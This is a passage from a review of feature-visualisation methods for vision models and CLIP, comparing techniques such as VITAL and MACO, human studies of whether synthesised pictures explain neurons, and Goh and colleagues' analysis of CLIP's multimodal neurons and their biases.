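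The gradient term in the 2021 objective has much the same effect. Both methods multiply lower-layer activations by an estimate of their influence on the neuron, so both would remove the white background in the earlier text example. But the arithmetic differs. In a network that only computes weighted sums and sets negative values to zero, the simplest LRP rule gives a relevance equal to activation times gradient. In the text example, the relevance is 2 for dark strokes, 0 for the white background and 0.5 for round letters. VITAL multiplies these values by the activations again, which gives 4, 0 and 0.5. The numbers are only a guide, because practical versions of LRP often modify the rule.

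The more important difference is how the methods use the product. The 2021 method weights it by a probe for the chosen theme and maximises the result. VITAL minimises the difference between the product and its values in real images, so exaggerating a feature increases the loss.

### A separate picture for each concept

To separate the concepts of a polysemantic neuron, *VITAL* takes 1,000 patches, divides them into clusters with k-means, and draws one picture per cluster, with 50 patches as reference images. The published examples are four channels of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

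| Channel | Concepts drawn separately |
|---|---|
| 485 | Burrito; dog's body |
| 909 | Mattress; racing car |
| 1431 | Abacus; bell pepper |
| 1524 | Submarine; lotion; bulbul (a songbird) |

VITAL's approach resembles the 2016 algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues, but their optimisation could drift away from its starting image. VITAL compares the picture with the cluster at every step, so drifting increases the loss.

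That stability also makes bad clusters harder to spot, because VITAL will draw a convincing picture even when a cluster's images only happen to resemble each other. As in 2016, someone has to choose the number of clusters. Four examples are too few to show how often the clusters match real differences in what the neuron responds to.

### How well the pictures work

VITAL tested whether its pictures are recognisable by drawing every ImageNet category three times for each of five networks, then using a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to choose the category name from all 1,000. The table shows how often the CLIP model's first choice was correct. "Fourier" is the older method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and the last column is for real ImageNet photographs that the network being visualised had classified correctly.

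| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.73% | 12.87% | 66.62% | 69.11% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.77% | 7.20% | 63.53% | 65.66% |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.87% | 9.33% | 58.70% | 70.64% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.67% | 3.93% | 68.17% | 64.78% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.30% | 17.53% | 55.97% | 65.83% |

For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures slightly more often than real photographs. MACO is not always VITAL's strongest competitor on this test. On ViT-L-32, plug-in inversion, an older method that relies on random changes to the image, reached 38.47%.

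These are all output neurons, which have a known category. The designers tested 90 inner neurons of the ResNet-50 with CoSy's two measures, using the 50 photographs that most activate each neuron as the control set. VITAL's pictures averaged an AUC of 0.56, so they activated the neurons about as strongly as those photographs did. MACO's averaged 0.26, even though MACO, unlike VITAL, maximises activation.

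The designers also ran a study with 58 volunteers, in three parts.

1. Participants saw a category name and rated how well each picture fitted it, from 1 to 5.
2. They saw image crops that strongly activate an inner neuron and rated how well VITAL's and MACO's pictures matched them.
3. They described a picture in their own words, without being told the category. A text encoder then measured how close each description was to the correct name.

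In the first two parts, VITAL got roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher. The second part favours VITAL because participants rated resemblance to the kind of image VITAL is designed to match. The third part is more convincing because participants had neither a name nor photographs to go by.

In a smaller study, 42 people predicted how covering part of an image would affect a neuron. For nine inner neurons, they were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL's pictures, 88.89% with MACO's and 87.30% with the Fourier method's. This gap is much smaller than the one in the ratings, so pictures that look far better may be only slightly more useful for predicting a neuron's behaviour.

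VITAL takes about 40 seconds to draw an output neuron, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. An inner neuron takes two to three minutes. At that speed, drawing six facets for each of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4's last convolutional layer would take around 640 hours on one machine.

### How much comes from the reference images?

VITAL's pictures may look realistic because it copies the statistics of real images, not because the network has learned anything realistic. This concern is strongest for output neurons. The category label selects the reference images, and the loss compares activations only in lower layers, so the output neuron has no influence on its own picture.

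*VITAL* reports how the choice of reference images affects the pictures. On the ResNet-50, CLIP still recognised 61.63% of the pictures when the reference images came from the test set, so the method doesn't need the network's own training images. With five reference images instead of 50, the figure was 57.60%. Adding 20 images from other categories to the reference set lowered it to 47.30%, and using random images from all categories gave incoherent pictures. These results show that the method is stable, but the choice of reference images largely determines what it draws.

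The ResNet-50 itself assigned 99.93% of the pictures to the right category even with the 20 unrelated images added, so this kind of accuracy is a poor check on quality. A more direct test of the objection would be to keep the reference images and replace the network with an untrained copy. If the pictures stayed recognisable, they would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

The designers also tried adding relevance weights for output neurons. The picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, then showed only the cap and the colour of the spores. People find a picture of the whole mushroom easier to recognise, but the partial picture is probably closer to what the network uses. The designers call this a trade-off between being easy to interpret and being faithful to the network.

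For inner neurons, the objection is weaker because the neuron's activations select the patches and the relevance weights filter them. The picture is best understood as a summary of the neuron's dataset examples with the irrelevant parts removed. Unlike activation maximisation, it can't reveal a stimulus missing from those examples.

### Inner layers without reference images

Zhu and Cangelosi still use activation maximisation, and apply the same procedure to three convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They optimise the magnitude and phase of the waves for 1,000 steps, with random shifts, rotations and rescaling. In the convolutional networks, the pictures progress from edges to textures to parts of objects. The transformer's pictures are more diffuse, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to attention and the model's size.

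The choice of units may be another reason. In the transformer, Zhu and Cangelosi draw single entries of the running total that passes from layer to layer, which holds 768 numbers for each patch. Ghiasi and colleagues had little success with such units in deeper layers and got better pictures from the MLP neurons. Zhu and Cangelosi judge their results by eye and do not separate facets. They report that the optimisation gets harder as models grow, and suggest that image generators might help.

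### Drawing from a text prompt

With CLIP, one can also start from a sentence and skip the neurons altogether. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, begin with noise and look for the image $x$ whose embedding best matches a prompt $p$:

$$\max_x\; \cos\bigl(V(A(x)),\, T(p)\bigr) + \text{Reg}(x).$$

$V$ and $T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $A$ is a random change to the image, and $\text{Reg}$ discourages unnatural images. The image starts at 64 by 64 pixels and grows to 224 by 224 over 3,400 steps.

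The pictures can combine concepts, such as a panda as a mad scientist, but they often confuse how the concepts relate. "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. The pictures also expose associations in the model. Another CLIP model classified 98% of the pictures for "a successful student in university" as men, and a safety filter flagged 94 of 100 pictures for one actress's name as sexual or otherwise unsafe. Kazemi and colleagues caution that CLIP may not show the same behaviour in its normal use, comparing images with text.

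An inverted picture shows what the whole model associates with a sentence, but not which neurons are responsible. The same term could in principle steer a neuron's picture if a prompt such as "a logo" replaced the example images that define a facet, though this would probably still need a filter like the one from 2021.

### Image generators

Another way to get natural pictures is to adjust the input of an image generator instead of the pixels, so that every candidate looks realistic. Fel and colleagues reject this because learned models of natural images can add things the neuron doesn't respond to. If a neuron responds only to fur, for example, a generator trained on photographs may add the rest of the dog. The VITAL paper describes diffusion models, which most current image generators use, as a promising route to photorealism, but raises the same concern.

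The risk is smaller when the generator only proposes pictures and the network under study scores them, as in Describe-and-Dissect and the macaque study by Lad and colleagues. Several pictures generated from the same description differ in their incidental details, so if they all score highly, the description is more likely to be the reason.

A program can also use synthesised pictures as an intermediate step. TEXTER, the method in *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026), finds the neurons that contribute to a classifier's decision and draws them with feature visualisation. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to get clearer concepts and turns them into a written explanation.

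### Finding facets by circuit

Patch clustering groups images that look alike, but a neuron may respond to such images for different reasons, and may respond to images that look different for the same reason. *PURE* (2024) therefore separates a neuron's examples by circuit, meaning the lower-layer neurons and connections that produced the activation. It assumes that each concept has its own circuit and finds these circuits with a partial backward pass through the network. Each circuit then becomes a "virtual" neuron. For example, *PURE* splits one real neuron into a unit for hairy dogs and another for mazes.

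Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and to shaggy rugs. Clustering by appearance would probably put these in two facets. If the same fur detectors activate the neuron in both cases, clustering by circuit would put them in one. The better method depends on whether the researcher wants to know what kinds of image activate the neuron or how the network detects them.

Unlike the fixed themes of 2021, both approaches can find facets that nobody thought to look for, but they don't give every neuron the same set of pictures to compare.

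### CLIP's vision transformers

None of these works repeats the 2021 faceted study with CLIP's vision transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues drew some of these models' neurons but didn't separate the facets. VITAL leaves these models to future work, and suggests extending its method to transformers with a version of LRP designed for attention. All its published pictures of inner neurons come from a ResNet-50.

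Such a study might do better to draw sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated both without knowing which was which, across all layers of a standard vision transformer, CLIP and the self-supervised model DINOv2. They found the features consistently easier to interpret than the neurons. The type of model also matters. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) found in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* that features from self-supervised and foundation models were harder to interpret than those from supervised ones.

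Finding reference images would also be difficult, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. ImageNet is the usual substitute, but its categories are mostly objects and animals, so it may contain few good examples of logos or printed words. A researcher could instead collect images for each theme, as in 2021, and give VITAL the 50 from each collection that most activate the neuron. Every neuron would then get the same set of facets, and weak activations within a collection would suggest that the neuron lacks that facet.

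## Do synthesised pictures tell people what a neuron does?

*VITAL*'s user study compared its pictures with those of other synthesis methods. A harder test is to compare them with photographs from the dataset that activate the neuron. These take almost no effort to collect, so a synthesised picture is only worth making if people learn something from it that the photographs don't show. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people pictures for a neuron and asking them to predict what activates it. Tests of text labels instead check whether the words fit the neuron's activations.

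### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested neurons in InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activates a neuron very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. To help, they also saw nine reference images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either photographs or synthesised pictures, and some trials had no reference images.

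Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 neurons. A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 neurons, varied the number of reference images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reference images | Participants | Synthesised | Photographs | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong, nine weak | 10 | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| One strong | 23 | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
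| Nine strong, nine weak | 23 | 72% | 91% | Not tested |

The synthesised pictures helped, but the photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, helped more. People also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs in the first experiment. Experts did no better than lay people in the second experiment. Neurons chosen for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, so a bad choice of neurons doesn't explain why photographs helped more.

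One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a neuron is to understand how it responds to natural images. That is reasonable, but people can still succeed at the task by matching subjects. Someone who has seen nine photographs of birds can choose a bird over a car without knowing which part of the bird the neuron responds to.

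### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, removed this shortcut. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, one with a square placed where it lowered the activation most and the other with a square placed where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the neuron more. Both copies showed the same scene, so participants had to know which part of it drove the neuron. If synthesised pictures isolate causes better than photographs do, participants should choose more accurately after seeing them.

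The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed data from 50 in each of five conditions. Accuracy was about 67% with synthesised pictures and 60% with no references. It was 66% to 67% in the other three conditions, which used photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four synthesised pictures, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible, a rule that ignores the neuron, would have been right 63% of the time.

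The task may be too hard to show a difference between the methods. For most neurons, accuracy was close to chance or just above it, and a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part that matters. But this was a direct test of the claim that synthesised pictures reveal what causes a neuron to respond, and the pictures showed no advantage.

The older pictures may partly explain the poor results. MACO's pictures did help in the study with 174 people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that this study used the same covering task with output neurons.

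### Nine networks and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs. More than 1,900 people answered questions about 767 neurons in nine networks, including two CLIP models. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network. Synthesised pictures helped less in every network, and the newer networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. In both CLIP models, neurons in later layers were easier to interpret than those in earlier layers. This is weak evidence that the last-layer neurons Goh and colleagues catalogued are also easier to interpret than earlier ones, though they studied a different CLIP model.

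The task so far had used the most extreme photographs available. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it with less extreme photographs for a ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50. At the first step, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so only one photograph in a hundred activated the neuron more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to 50% when they were synthesised pictures.

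Facets may explain part of this drop. The researchers considered whether the harder photographs might belong to a different kind of behaviour from the references, but ruled this out because each neuron's activations formed a smooth distribution without separate peaks. But that distribution shows only how strongly the images activate the neuron, not what they depict. A neuron could respond most to Spider-Man's costume and slightly less to the printed word "spider", with no gap between the two ranges of activation. The references would then all show the costume, while the test photograph might show the word. Pictures of separate facets would be most useful in such a case, but the experiment didn't include any.

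### Answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which carry almost no information about it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could apparently use the weakly activating references to work out what the neuron does not respond to.

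Elimination is probably easier with photographs than with synthesised pictures, so it may have widened the gap that Borowski and colleagues found. It can't fully explain the gap, because participants also scored nine points higher with photographs when they saw only one strongly activating image and couldn't use elimination.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this flaw. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The study analysed answers from 377 people about sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers. On a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect click is 100, features from CLIP scored 79.7, compared with 86 for a transformer of the same size trained on labelled images. Participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, which had the lowest click score (71). People may therefore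 learn little from a picture they feel they understand, which is a reason to prefer prediction tests to ratings.

Every participant saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the study can't show what the synthesised picture contributed. The comparison between synthesised pictures and photographs therefore still rests on tests from 2020 to 2023, which used the older method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

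### Comparing activations layer by layer

A synthesised picture might be a poor guide because the network processes it differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, measured this for InceptionV1's output neurons, whose categories are known. In every layer, they compared the activations produced by two images, using a rank correlation. This is high if the units that are most active for one image are also the most active for the other. They averaged the correlation over three kinds of pair:

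- $s_{\text{same}}$: two photographs from the same category, such as two cats
- $s_{\text{diff}}$: photographs from different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- $s_{\text{vis}}$: a photograph and the synthesised picture for the same category

They then rescaled the results so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of cats, and 0 means as similar as a cat and an aeroplane:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

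For example, with invented correlations of 0.5 for the same category, 0.3 for different categories and 0.32 for the synthesised picture, the similarity would be 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between responses to synthesised and natural images was close to zero. These layers responded to a synthesised cat and a real cat about as differently as they did to an aeroplane and a real cat. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthesised pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

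Even a good synthesised picture is likely to resemble the photographs less than they resemble each other. Photographs of aeroplanes, for example, tend to share a blue sky, which a picture that isolates what drives the neuron should leave out. Colours and fine textures can also differ harmlessly. But these explanations work best for early layers and don't easily explain a similarity near zero in middle layers that respond to parts of objects. The test covered one network and one method of synthesis, and its designers recommend running it on every new method. VITAL would probably do better, partly because it is designed to match lower-layer activations to those of photographs.

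Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can make its visualisations misleading while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged.

### What the highest activation can't guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of synthesis can be reliable for every network if it only searches for the images with extreme activations. They treat a neuron as a function $f$ that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the activations themselves, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user then applies some rule $D$ to predict the activation for any new image $x$.

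Always guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule and every neuron $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same type that has exactly the same visualisation, but for which

$$\sup_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the largest error the rule makes on any image. A second theorem shows that the user can't even be sure whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

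A function with one input shows why. Suppose that $f$ never decreases, and goes from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. It could stay below 0.1 until $x = 0.9$ and then rise sharply, or it could pass 0.9 by $x = 0.1$ and then level off. Both versions have the same minimum and maximum, but at $x = 0.5$ one is below 0.1 and the other is above 0.9.

The result depends on what the user already knows about $f$. It holds for neural networks in general, for trained networks, and for piecewise linear functions, which include most of the calculation inside CLIP's convolutional models. Knowing that $f$ is convex, or that it is linear with more than one input, doesn't help. The visualisation guarantees accurate predictions only if the user knows that $f$ is constant or linear with a single input. If the user knows that $f$ changes slowly enough from image to image, they can at least tell from the visualisation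 whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem describes the worst case. Real neurons tend to respond similarly to similar images, and people who rely on this do much better than chance, as the 82% in the first experiment shows. The theorem means that this knowledge must come from something other than the picture. Drawing six facets wouldn't solve the problem, because a few images, whether synthesised or photographed, don't determine how an unrestricted function responds to other images. But a researcher can measure a neuron's activation on millions of photographs, which are the kind of input we want to understand.

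### What optimisation can separate

The case for synthesised pictures is strongest when photographs fit two explanations. For example, the synthesised pictures for InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, suggest that it detects cats and cars separately rather than something they have in common.

The two-photograph task barely measures this kind of insight. If a neuron's top photographs all show Spider-Man in front of skyscrapers, someone who wrongly thinks it detects skyscrapers will still choose the right photograph. The covering task does require people to separate the hero from the buildings. Synthesised pictures did as well as photographs in that task, but were at least ten points worse in the two-photograph task with a full set of references. This fits the defence, but it is weak evidence because the tasks differ in so many ways.

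Another defence of synthesised pictures is that people should use them alongside photographs. The mixed condition in the covering task didn't improve accuracy, though each synthesised picture replaced a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the combination, and advise using synthesised pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm conclusions about it. For 4e:55, this would mean using the pictures to form the hypothesis that two separate things activate the neuron, then measuring its activation on photographs of cats without cars and cars without cats.

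### A fair test for facets

None of these prediction tests used faceted pictures, so the results are stronger evidence against ordinary feature visualisation than against the faceted kind. The tests from 2020 to 2023 used sets of pictures synthesised with a diversity term, not with chosen themes. Colin and colleagues showed one MACO picture per feature.

A fair test would have to separate the benefit of showing facets from the benefit of showing more images. With six themes, it could compare these conditions.

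| References | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| One ordinary synthesised picture | How much a single picture tells people |
| Six synthesised pictures with a diversity term | Whether extra pictures help without chosen themes |
| Six facet pictures, one for each theme | Whether choosing the themes helps |
| Six photographs, the most activating for each theme | Whether synthesis adds anything to sorted photographs |
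| The six most activating photographs overall | Whether sorting the photographs helps |
| Six photographs from the middle of the ranking | How well people do with almost no information |

The photographs should be cropped, since *PURE* shows that cropping removes parts of an image irrelevant to the neuron. A further condition could show each facet picture beside a photograph, as Nguyen and colleagues did using the closest real image from each picture's cluster.

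The choice of test images matters as much. If a pair shows a face and a logo, people can answer by recognising the theme. Both images should therefore share a theme, such as two logos, with only one activating the neuron. Some pairs should come from themes the neuron doesn't respond to, and people should be able to answer "neither", because faceted feature visualisation produces a face picture even for a neuron that ignores faces. Activations should range from moderate to strong, and some images should show only one of two things that normally occur together, such as Spider-Man without skyscrapers.

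The neurons should include some with related facets and some that respond to unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives examples of both, a neuron for knives, forks and spoons and another for dice and poetry, but describes the distinction as subjective. Including neurons of the second kind would show how often a fixed list of themes misses something a neuron responds to.

Such a test would need more people than the 2021 test, which had 50 participants per condition and a margin of error of three to four points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two conditions, a similar test would need up to about 125 people in each, or 750 for all six. Comparing accuracy on individual themes would take even more people.

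## What did the two methods reveal about CLIP when they were used together?

Goh and colleagues combined synthesised pictures with photographs, printed words and, for three neurons, hundreds of images that they labelled by hand.

The researchers first found a neuron through the text search, dataset examples or pictures of printed words. They then looked at its ordinary and faceted pictures, its dataset examples, and the English words that activated it most when printed in an image. To name the neurons in their overview, they looked at hundreds of images that activate each one. They sorted these neurons by hand into families such as regions, people, emotions, religions, art styles, holidays and brands. OpenAI also lists neurons 17, 202 and 310, which appear to count, and neuron 1640, which responds to signs of digital alteration.

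It is hard to tell how much the text search contributed. Goh and colleagues credit it with making neurons easy to discover, but they don't name any neuron they found with it. The main findings are based on the following evidence.

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The Spider-Man neuron | Dataset examples |
| The expression each emotion neuron responds to | Face facets |
| Sums such as "bored = relaxed + grumpy" | Weights derived from text |
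| The share of neurons that represent regions | Printed words |
| The title of a South African television drama | Feature visualisation |
| How selective the Donald Trump neuron is | Images labelled by hand |
| What activates an Africa neuron at different strengths | Images labelled by hand |

### How many neurons make sense?

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 38 (76%) to be interpretable. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, with facets that each made sense, and the researchers could not explain the remaining three (6%). The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%, which would be about 1,640 to 2,250 of the layer's 2,560 neurons.

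The interval accounts for random variation in which neurons were sampled, but not for mistakes in judging them. The researchers decided for themselves whether a neuron made sense, and they report no results for a harder test, which is whether the descriptions predict its response to new images. In the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues, even the best one-concept labels had a correlation of only about 0.2 with neuron activations in other networks.

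Goh and colleagues also had the impression that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions in the layer's activations. They could have tested this by mixing 50 random directions into the sample without telling the judges which were which.

### Emotions in the face facet

The emotion neurons show the benefit of fixed themes most clearly. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy", so an ordinary synthesised picture might show mostly letters. The face facet instead shows a facial expression for each neuron, such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. Because the pictures share a theme, comparing them helps to show how the neurons differ.

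The other evidence shows that these neurons respond to much more than facial expressions. The surprise neuron also activates for "OMG!" and "WTF", and for faces that are mostly hidden. Another neuron, which Goh and colleagues associate with feeling creative, responds to art studios. The method draws a face for any neuron, so its picture for the creative neuron could make facial expression seem more important than it is. The "silly expression" neuron is simpler. It responds most to the pouting "duckface" pose and to peace signs, so a face picture would probably show much of what it responds to.

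A face facet would probably make CLIP's neuron for mental illness look like a neuron for sadness, because the neuron responds weakly to sad or stressed faces. When the researchers labelled images by hand, they found that content about mental illness activated it most strongly. Words that activate the neuron include "depression", "therapy" and insults such as "psycho". Sports, exercise and music events had the most negative activation values.

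Goh and colleagues add that these neurons respond to cues people associate with emotions, which may not match what anyone in the picture feels. Facial expressions are not reliable evidence of emotion, and the word "sad" on a poster may not describe the person next to it.

### Region neurons and a television drama

Region neurons have even more facets. One neuron may respond to a country's name, architecture, politicians, clothing and wildlife, and to the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also activate for their region on a world map, even when the map has no labels. The regions range in size from the whole northern hemisphere to the West Coast of the United States.

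The broader neurons don't always respond to places inside their region. The Europe neuron activates for the names of European cities, but the general United States neuron mostly doesn't activate for those of American cities, which activate narrower neurons instead. Someone who searches for "United States" and examines only the top result could therefore underestimate how much of the layer represents the country.

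Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of RN50x4's neurons, or roughly 100, are regional. They took the five printed words that activate each neuron most, grouped the neurons by how many of those words were geographic, and estimated what share of each group was regional. Counting only neurons whose five words were all geographic gave between 2% and 4% for the other CLIP models.

These figures depend on which neurons one counts as geographic, because some neurons for other concepts also respond to places. A neuron for cold also activates for the Arctic on a map, and one for entrepreneurship activates for California. An angel neuron responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. A weak response to part of one map could be an accident, so Goh and colleagues recommend checking how a neuron responds to several maps and to the names of places in the region.

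One of the first pictures the researchers synthesised for a South African neuron contained the text "Imbewu". They didn't know the word, so they looked it up and learned that it was the title of a South African television drama. The optimisation started from noise, and a penalty on unnatural images is very unlikely to spell out a title, so the letters must reflect something the network had learned. The researchers had learned a checkable fact from a synthesised picture, although the dataset examples might have shown the same title.

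RN50x4 has neurons for three regions of Africa, which surprised Goh and colleagues because the training data was in English. But only about 4% of the model's region neurons are for Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. CLIP may still be able to distinguish African countries, since it can also represent them with combinations of neurons.

### The Donald Trump neuron at every level of activation

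Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they studied. They suspect that CLIP is more likely to develop a neuron for a person who appears often in the training data and provokes strong reactions. The data dates from 2019, and they think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

A conditional probability plot helps show what activates the Trump neuron. For each level of activation, it gives the proportion of images that belong to each category, such as pictures of Trump himself or of his political symbols.

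1. Divide the range between the neuron's lowest and highest activation into equal intervals.
2. Run images through the network until each interval contains a fixed number of them. Very high and very low activations are so rare that this can take millions of images.
3. Have a person sort the images into categories without seeing the activations.
4. For each interval, calculate the percentage of images in each category.

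For the Trump neuron, this took about 650 images from a validation set with the same distribution as CLIP's training data. The plot shows activation in standard deviations from zero because the raw numbers have an arbitrary scale. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures and effigies. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

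Hiding the activations makes it harder for the labeller to fit the categories to the expected result. It does not fully prevent this, because the labeller chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind and can guess that a photograph of Trump produces a high activation. This matters less for a recognisable politician than for a vague category such as "stressed expression".

Goh and colleagues point out that the plot shows the neuron's precision at each level but not its recall. Suppose a million images include 1,000 of Trump, and the neuron responds strongly to 400 of them and barely at all to the other 600. The interval around zero might contain 900,000 images, so a sample of 50 from it would probably include none of those 600. The plot would show almost 100% Trump at the highest activations and 0% near zero, even though the neuron missed most of the pictures of him.

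The researchers also collected photographs of well-known people giving speeches and measured the neuron's activation for each person. This test can reveal low recall if the photographs are representative. The photographs came from an image search, and the researchers removed any that didn't clearly show the person's face.

They also noticed that pictures related to black and gay rights had strongly negative values. The labelled set contained only four such images, so they searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each. Most scored roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations, with rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. consistently at −4 or below.

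These values come from the step before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. They show what lowers the neuron's activation, but later parts of the network receive zero whether an image's value is −5 or −1.

### What an Africa neuron responds to most of the time

Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images in the same way for what they call the East Africa neuron. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names, maps, website addresses, and the logos of phone companies and television networks. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent. It was the first neuron they had studied closely in which the type of image changed so clearly between medium and strong activations.

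Their explanation is that a person's apparent ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but appears in every picture of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. Suppose that, among a million images, 200 show a relevant flag or country name and activate the neuron at 30 standard deviations, while 20,000 show only people and activate it at 8. The 100 images that activate the neuron most would all show flags or names, but 99% of all the images that activate it would show only people.

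In ordinary photographs, this neuron would mostly respond to how people look, which matters far more for bias than its response to national symbols. Someone who looked only at dataset examples would conclude that it is a neuron for national symbols. Facet pictures might help reveal both responses, with flags or names in one picture and a face in another. But the optimisation pushes every picture towards a high score, so the pictures alone can't show which facet causes most of the everyday activations.

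The neurons that Zimmermann and colleagues tested might change subject in the same way, even though their activations formed a smooth distribution.

The neuron's name is doubtful. According to the caption of Goh and colleagues' plot, the word that activates it most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa. They may have mislabelled the neuron or plotted a different one. They also say they lacked the cultural knowledge to understand the subtler differences between the model's three Africa neurons. This is a general problem with naming neurons by hand, because the labeller may not recognise what the images have in common.

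### Conjoined neurons

The neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip is one of several whose subjects seem to be linked by spelling. Another responds to Christmas and the word "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such neurons conjoined. The subjects overlap superficially in one facet, here the printed word, but the neuron also responds to each subject in other forms, such as photographs of Philadelphia and of the Philippines, which need not look alike.

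This puts conjoined neurons between two familiar cases. A neuron that responded only to the letters "Phil" would detect one simple pattern. InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron responds to two things that share no apparent pattern. A conjoined neuron has a shared pattern, but that pattern doesn't account for everything it responds to.

Goh and colleagues suggest three reasons for the overlap. It may be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some cases, for example in very large type. Or sharing a neuron may help the network store more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers could test the first explanation by examining copies of the model saved during training. If it is correct, the neuron should respond to the shared letters first and to the separate subjects later.

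These resemblances may also be due to chance, because each subject has many facets and some unrelated pairs will be alike in at least one of them. A fair test would list the subjects of many polysemantic neurons, shuffle them into random pairs, and check whether the real pairs have similar spellings more often than the shuffled ones.

Dreyer and colleagues found confusions over ambiguous words, including in larger CLIP models. This is more a parallel than a replication, because their finding involves autoencoder features and much of the ambiguity comes from the text embeddings, whereas a conjoined neuron is part of the image encoder.

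### Associations that matter for bias

Some of the associations could harm people. OpenAI reports that neuron 1895, for the Middle East, is associated with terrorism, and that neuron 395, for immigration, responds to Latin America. Neuron 1257 activates for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compares this to earlier incidents in which other systems tagged photographs in ways it considers unacceptable.

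Printed words revealed a similar link to religion. One neuron responds to "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", but also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Activations across the whole layer were also similar for "Terrorist" and "Muslims", so the association isn't limited to that neuron.

A neuron that responds to two things doesn't prove that the model will treat them alike, because the output also depends on the other neurons and on the task. Goh and colleagues suggest that a neuron for a sensitive subject could be useful. For example, a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. The sums for emotion words are closer to evidence of biased behaviour, because they connect neurons for groups of people to the words in captions.

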